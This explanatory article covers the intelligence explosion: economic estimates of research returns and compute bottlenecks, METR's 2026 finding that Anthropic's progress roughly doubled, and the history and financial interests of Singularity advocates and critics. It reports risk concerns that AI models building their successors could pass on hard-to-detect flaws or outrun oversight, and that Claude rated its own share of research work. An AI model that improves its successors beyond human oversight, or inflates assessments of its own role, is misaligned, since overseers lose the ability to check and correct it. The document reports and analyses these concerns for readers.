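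A single doubling return treats a large enough group of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates separate returns for efficiency, which adds AI workers, and for capability, which lets them do more kinds of research task. Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's time horizons and data on how long different tasks take people.

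The estimated capability return is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), and the estimated efficiency return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion in this model requires both to exceed 1, which happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of them. These estimates suggest that the loop is more likely to stall because the number of AI systems a fixed stock of computers can run grows too slowly than because some research tasks stay beyond those systems, which is the more common expectation.

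### Experiments need computers too

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments, because many promising ideas fail when tested. If the computing power available for experiments doesn't grow, most of the AI researchers in a laboratory of a million might have to wait their turn.

Economists would ask whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. A farmer can bring in a harvest with many workers or with a few workers and a large machine, so labour and machinery are substitutes. Bus drivers and buses are complements, because a company with ten buses gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions.

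Suppose labour and computing power carry equal weight in the standard formula, and a laboratory increases its researchers without buying more computers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 (the borderline) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 2,550 times |

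If researchers and compute are complements, output has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion from software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. They think this is fairly implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If researchers and compute are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

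Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee.

They analysed the data in two ways. In the first, the input is computing power. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a 2.58% rise in computing per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 means that computing and staff are strong substitutes. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still moved spending from staff towards computing, as a company does when it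 cannot do without the more expensive input. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The first result allows for an explosion and the second nearly rules out one driven by software alone, but both are uncertain. The first depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing. Under an alternative method the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, too close to 1 for the data to show whether it is above or below, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that The Information, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis this gives every company the same number of large experiments every year,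 and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. They could choose experiments more carefully, remove bugs beforehand, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, or work on prompting and other methods that need little computing. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu, discussing their second analysis, point out that more efficient training doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the most advanced models, because it makes both the models and the experiments larger.

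Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which Eth and Davidson take as encouraging. Whitfill and Wu answer that the ability to extrapolate affects whether an explosion occurs only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

Like computing power, training data is an outside input that could run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions it, but the economic estimates mostly leave it out.

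### Software, chips and factories

If the software loop stalls for lack of computers, AI might still help design better chips or produce more of them. Each round of improvement would take longer, though. Training a new model takes months, but a new chip usually takes a year or more to get from design to production, and a factory takes several years to build.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The slower loops have better odds partly because returns to hardware research have been high. Eth and Davidson cite a doubling return of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that these figures include some gains that came from practice and large-scale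 production rather than research. Another reason is that building a second factory of the same design adds computing power without requiring a new idea.

The loops can also reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so software need not pass the threshold alone. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The date deserves little weight, because Ord discusses their work among models that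 treat feedback as continuous. Delays such as the years it takes to build a factory matter most in the loops they add to software.

### What the estimates can settle

The central estimates for software are close to 1, and their ranges include values above and below it. That is enough to reject both the claim that falling research productivity makes an explosion impossible and Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" happen. The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Eth and Davidson start from the same Epoch figure as Davidson and Houlden, and Tadepalli relies largely on earlier studies of efficiency.

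Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. But Tadepalli's model does not cover computing power for experiments, so even a perfect measurement of the rate would not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

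Evidence that AI already speeds up research cannot answer the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which today's output becomes tomorrow's input, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more human labour or computing power. AI research has long had a feedback loop. A company whose engineers work twice as fast with AI has one too, but its doubling return could still be below 1.

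The return will also change. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what fixed hardware can do. An explosion could therefore start and then fade, or the return could drop below 1 before AI can take over the research. They infer that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon. Ord would count a measured return above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, and he recommends also tracking whether the return rises or falls as AI improves.

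## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. People cite these figures as evidence that AI does a share of the work, that it makes progress faster, or that it has started a loop that would keep accelerating progress even if a company added no staff or computers. Each of these claims can be true without the next. A company could hand a quarter of its work to AI and go no faster, if people spent the time they saved checking the results. A company might also double its pace and then stay at that pace for years.

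### The share of the work

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its own programs in May, and Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures research very well, because a longer program may be no better and writing code is only part of research.

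In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how far Claude has taken over the company's research and development work. According to the index, the share of work at level AL4, where Claude leads and people supervise, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models made the ratings, so its product was assessing its own role. If the ratings were inflated equally in both months, the true August share would be lower than 26%, but the rise would still be real.

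Claude's share of the work can also rise because it adds new tasks. Suppose engineers complete 74 tasks a week and Claude adds 26 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude then leads 26% of the work, but the engineers are doing as much as before and the extra experiments may be worth little.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up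 its own development?*

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested research agents. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers online. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

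Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different approach harshly. But the result fits a pattern in which agents can do most of the steps of research without producing a finished piece that experts accept. Claude does better when it only has to choose one step. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

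Progress on such tests has been uneven. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 50.3%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* on the blog thezvi. An unreleased system known as Model 2 then scored 62.8%.

### From faster people to faster progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that they got about 12 times as much done as they would without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR, the organisation behind the time horizon measure, considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

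Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become difficult to run. In early 2025 METR let developers use AI on some tasks and not on others, and found that using AI slowed them down. When METR tried to update the study, some developers avoided finishing the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the AI agent ran. METR (2026) concluded in February that its new estimate was probably a bad proxy for the real effect.

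Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individuals would greatly overstate how much it speeds up AI progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of research work, and finding better algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data. For example, if faster engineering sped up the search for algorithms by 25%, and algorithms made up 70% of progress, overall progress would be 17.5% faster.

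### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

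METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. At the later rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

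The answer depends on which models and which method go into the calculation:

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons the estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

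To find out how much of the acceleration came from AI, METR had to rule out other causes. It was confident that training runs, though still growing, had not begun to grow faster, which eliminates only one other explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Taken literally, the guess means that AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

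METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. There is some direct evidence of this for Mythos Preview, which was a large step up from earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement that the people behind the advances had made them "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". An earlier acceleration across the industry came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting, and found that three of the measures had sped up. Researchers can discover a method like reasoning models without help from AI, so faster progress does not prove that AI is helping to build itself.

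Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

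### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. In it, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The later card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of about 1.7 times.

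Much of the difference between 1.7 and METR's 1.9 comes from unreleased models. METR included three that had finished training between July and October. They were the newest models on the chart and scored well, so they made the recent part of the line steeper. Anyone who used only released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd made a check of that kind with public data and found that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

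The remaining difference comes largely from what each document set out to establish. METR gave its best estimate of the current pace, with a wide margin of error. The system card reported on whether a doubling had happened and lasted. If the true figure were 1.8, "about twice as fast" and "not yet a sustained doubling" would both be fair descriptions.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It judged that the public report "overall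 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

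### Would the loop keep going by itself?

METR could not tell whether the acceleration at Anthropic would sustain itself, because the company's computing power was growing throughout. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computers or data would hold back progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would matter more soon.

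Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They multiplied three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They estimated the effect of research effort on algorithms at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the effect of algorithms on capability, and got about 6.5. The product therefore passes 1 if one extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. One point is the difference between Claude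 Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to research, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain. They consider even the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research, so they judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

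This judgement is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but one estimate in their survey of the evidence has it growing tenfold. If only that assumption changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop's 9% is enough to pass it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

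The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising. Polls at Anthropic also suggest a rise, since staff reported that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. At the threshold of 15% a point, productivity takes five points to double, so if the two models were less than five points apart, the latest gains would be above the threshold. But METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and the calculation treats the productivity of individuals as the output of the whole laboratory.

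A loop that passes the test might later fail it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the training process until the parts it cannot improve limit further progress. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips uses half of their capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI made such improvements and slow down when they ran out. METR's measurement of one year's acceleration is equally consistent with a growth spurt and with the early stage of an intelligence explosion.

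### Nordhaus's tests

A self-sustaining loop inside AI companies could leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. William Nordhaus, an American economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs of a wider effect in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. This is close to Hanson's new mode of growth, but Nordhaus checked existing statistics for evidence that it was approaching.

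His argument, like Whitfill and Wu's, depends on substitution, but across the whole economy. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it. If computing substitutes well for workers, its owners receive a growing share of income, and growth depends increasingly on the part of the economy that improves fastest. If it substitutes poorly, cheap computing soon adds little. Consumers' choices matter too. They may spend a larger share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, which draws the economy towards the fast-growing sector, or they may spend the savings on things like health care and education, where productivity rises slowly.

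Nordhaus derived tests from this. If a singularity were near, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and consumers were not shifting their spending the way the theory required. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away.

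His data ended before the current wave of AI, and at least one of his indicators has probably moved since. Worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so information technology should now be a larger share of total capital. That shows how much companies are investing, but not whether the investment makes the economy more productive. The revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors still provide most of the money they spend.

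There is little sign of faster growth elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years, less than half a percent a year. Their forecasts may be wrong, and Nordhaus's tests would probably detect a change late because firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. For now, though, repeating his productivity test with these answers would give the same result he got.

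The contrast with METR's findings may come from which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research and other work that a computer can check, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could keep getting better at making algorithms efficient while improving much more slowly at running a clinic or managing a building site. AI research would then accelerate, but growth in the wider economy might hardly change.

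## Who has promoted or opposed the idea, and what interests do they have?

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from companies that sell AI, so readers may reasonably question it. People had a stake in the Singularity long before those companies existed. Since the 1990s, some have organised to bring it about and others to prevent it, and quite a few have used the idea to sell courses, books or shares. Several of the best-known people involved have changed sides.

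### From believers to activists

Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Other Extropians soon used it for an activist, a "friend of the Singularity" who tries to make it happen. Yudkowsky turned this into a creed in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He wrote that a Singularitarian believes that the Singularity is possible, that it would be a secular, non-mystical event and good for the world, and that people should work towards it. He no longer meets this definition himself. Kurzweil's 2005 definition was much milder. It included anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, so even a determined opponent could meet it.

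Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a mind so intelligent would also work out the right thing to do. Within eight months he had begun to doubt this, since a system could be extremely good at achieving goals that were terrible for people. He and the institute then shifted their focus from how to build a superintelligence to how to build a "friendly" one.

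By the time it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, its staff mostly worked on the mathematics of keeping such a system safe. They later concluded that nobody was likely to solve the problem in time. The institute now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, argue for one in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

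### The Summits and the university

The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, conferences held from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson, who had worked in philanthropy, founded them, according to a press release that archerships reposted in *Compounded fluffy*. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was also one of the institute's main donors. The partners for 2008 included his hedge fund, Clarium Capital, along with a venture capital firm, an AI start-up and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

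The audience grew to more than 800 people at the New York Summit, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*, and a weekend ticket cost $498. If all of them had paid full price, the institute would have taken about $400,000. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists AI researchers as speakers alongside Intel's chief technology officer, an IBM researcher and a correspondent from the financial news channel CNBC. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, joked that attendees were looking for the "hockey stick", the sudden upward turn that start-ups hope to see in their sales graphs.

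The Summits mattered more for the introductions people made there than for ticket sales. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to start the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Thiel there. His Founders Fund became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind get funding. Altman was partly teasing, and Yudkowsky did not take the remark as a compliment, but the meeting with Thiel supports what Altman said about DeepMind.

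Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, whose X Prize Foundation runs technology competitions. It opened the following year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with Google among its early backers, and was never an accredited university. Its ten-week summer course cost $25,000, and executives paid more than $10,000 for about a week. The executives mostly learned how fast-improving technologies might disrupt their industries. This is the loose business sense of "singularity", which doesn't require superintelligence. Vinge's version, in which the future can't be predicted beyond a certain point, would be bad for such a business because no course could prepare anyone for that future.

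At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute, whose people actually expected superintelligence, sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University. The university taught executives about disruption and had by then become a for-profit company.

### Who was who in 2008

*IEEE Spectrum* devoted most of its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. In announcing the issue, the magazine described a wide area of debate between "fervent believers" and "extreme skeptics". A two-page chart by Paul Wallich, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), sorted prominent people by what they thought would happen.

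Wallich's chart sorted people only roughly. It coloured Nick Bostrom green, for a "true believer" who expected the Singularity within 30 years. Bostrom complained that the same chart correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033. He could still have thought it more likely than not by 2038, when the 30 years ended, but that would not be fervent belief. The magazine also gave as his central argument that people would one day regret not having brought the Singularity about sooner, a view he did not hold. A scale from believer to sceptic is a poor fit for someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely and dangerous but is unsure when it will arrive.

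The doubters in the issue had different reasons. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil relied on, thought the Singularity would never happen. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, argued that the story's boldness helps protect it, because it dares people to take seriously things they had thought impossible, and their ordinary disbelief begins to look timid. The science journalist John Horgan called it a religious vision and an escapist fantasy, at a time when scientists had wars and epidemics to worry about. The two camps were still on good enough terms that Horgan spoke at the Summit a few months later, as did the magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, who had introduced the issue under the headline "Waiting for the Rapture".

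Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his book on minds and self-reference, told the magazine that the Singularity might happen some day, but he doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries. He thought life and intelligence were far more complex than Singularitarians seemed to believe. In 2023, after using large language models, he said in a podcast interview that his beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind, a prospect he found terrifying. He had changed his mind about how fast AI might improve, but the same year he published a scornful essay about a piece GPT-4 had written in his voice, so he had not decided that current systems think or write well.

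The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his view less. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil's 2005 book, he accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds a century later. He thought both were less likely than Kurzweil's readers supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, disease or climate change. In 2022 he went to OpenAI for two years to work on safety. He had never called the Singularity impossible, so he mostly changed his mind about when it might happen and what was worth doing about it.

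None of these conversions settles anything, since an intelligent person can be wrong both before and after changing their mind. But Hofstadter's deserves more attention than an executive's enthusiasm, because he had spent decades arguing that human thought was too subtle for the AI industry's methods, had no product to sell, and disliked his new conclusion. His change of mind rests largely on seeing what the models could do, though, which other people can judge for themselves.

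### Raising money on the prospect

David Wood, then a smartphone industry executive, predicted in *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that within a few years a long-term business plan without a section on the Singularity would look incompetent, though this took longer than he expected.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, used the word "Singularity" openly. While raising a technology fund of nearly $100 billion in 2017, he told an industry conference that he was in a hurry to collect the money because the Singularity would come within about thirty years. AI companies have usually preferred to speak of AGI. When asked in 2019 how OpenAI would make money, Altman said the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return, and he said he meant it when the audience laughed.

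Anthropic has since had to put its expectations in a legal document, the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In it, the company says that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). On its website for the share sale, Anthropic quotes its founders as writing that AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates" if people manage it well. That is close to what Hanson means by a singularity, though the founders give no figure.

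The prospectus treats recursive self-improvement chiefly as a risk. Anthropic warns that its growing use of AI in its own research may increase its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures for them. Models that help build their successors might also pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors in an amended version that future models may soon cross its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress. It said it had not found that any current model had crossed it, but admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. It also did not expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

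In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the company's IPO filing, in his own words, as a plan to "close the loop" and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that the company itself says new models drive its customers' use and therefore its revenue, and that continuous releases are part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He had asked for coordinated restraint, so the release did not break a promise, but it did show how hard it would be for Anthropic to slow down alone.

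The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion just over a year earlier and at $965 billion in May. The company has committed to spend close to $800 billion over the coming decade, mostly on computing. It can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so its managers have a strong reason to believe that AI will keep improving and to persuade others that it will.

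Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, thinks the share sale makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. He compares this with the rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be taken up to heaven before the end of the world. Gruber overstates what a buyer has to believe. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the $1.5 trillion valuation some investors expected is about 22 times annual revenue. That is expensive, but revenue had risen by nearly half in three months, and a few more years of much slower growth could justify the price without any intelligence explosion. Buyers could still lose money for ordinary reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm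 Apollo, who thinks AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry.

We can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from Anthropic's share price either. The shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that buyers gain if the fears are exaggerated, and that the shares will not matter if the fears are right. An investor who believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone should therefore value the shares by what happens in the other 90%, because she could not spend the proceeds of a sale if everyone died. She would pay about the same price as an investor who thought the danger was zero.

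### Why would a company advertise its dangers?

Some critics think warnings that AI might end the world are a form of advertising, because they imply that the technology is powerful. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims but treats them as alarming instead of hopeful. A company can also do this when it warns about its own products.

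Companies also include warnings in a prospectus for legal reasons. American law makes them liable if they mislead investors or leave out an important fact, so their lawyers list every risk they can think of. Even so, Anthropic's list is long, taking up 93 of 335 pages. The list from SpaceX, which also develops AI and sold shares in June, takes up 38 of a little over 250 pages. The same law gives investors less protection against excessive optimism about the future. It is much easier for them to sue over a false sales figure than over a sincere statement that begins "we believe".

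The histories of the people involved also count against advertising as the main explanation. Good and Vinge both worried about controlling such machines, and neither had an AI company to promote. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were unhappy with its approach to safety. But people can sincerely hold beliefs that also serve their interests. The founders thought that careful developers should be at the frontier, so they started another AI company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors went on, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). He may be right, but a company with investors also has a financial interest in believing this.

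People who doubt or fear the Singularity also have interests. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company developing an alternative. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends on donors who take its warnings seriously. Authors on every side sell books, and a book that predicts moderate change over several decades is hard to sell.

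### A faith with computers?

The comparison with religion goes back at least to the 1990s, when the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, developed it in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), where he compared the popular books of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one and to give the faithful new bodies suited to it. Geraci found the same sequence in the books about AI, in which human bodies are slow and mortal, history is heading for a great transformation, and people will live on afterwards as software or in bodies that do not decay.

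The match with Kurzweil is close, since intelligence fills the universe in his sixth epoch. The match is much looser with Good, who did not promise people new bodies, and with Hanson, whose singularity is a change in how fast the economy doubles. Geraci was studying how the idea works in a culture and did not claim to have refuted it. He also argued that its story of salvation has practical uses, because it brings prestige and research money to robotics and AI.

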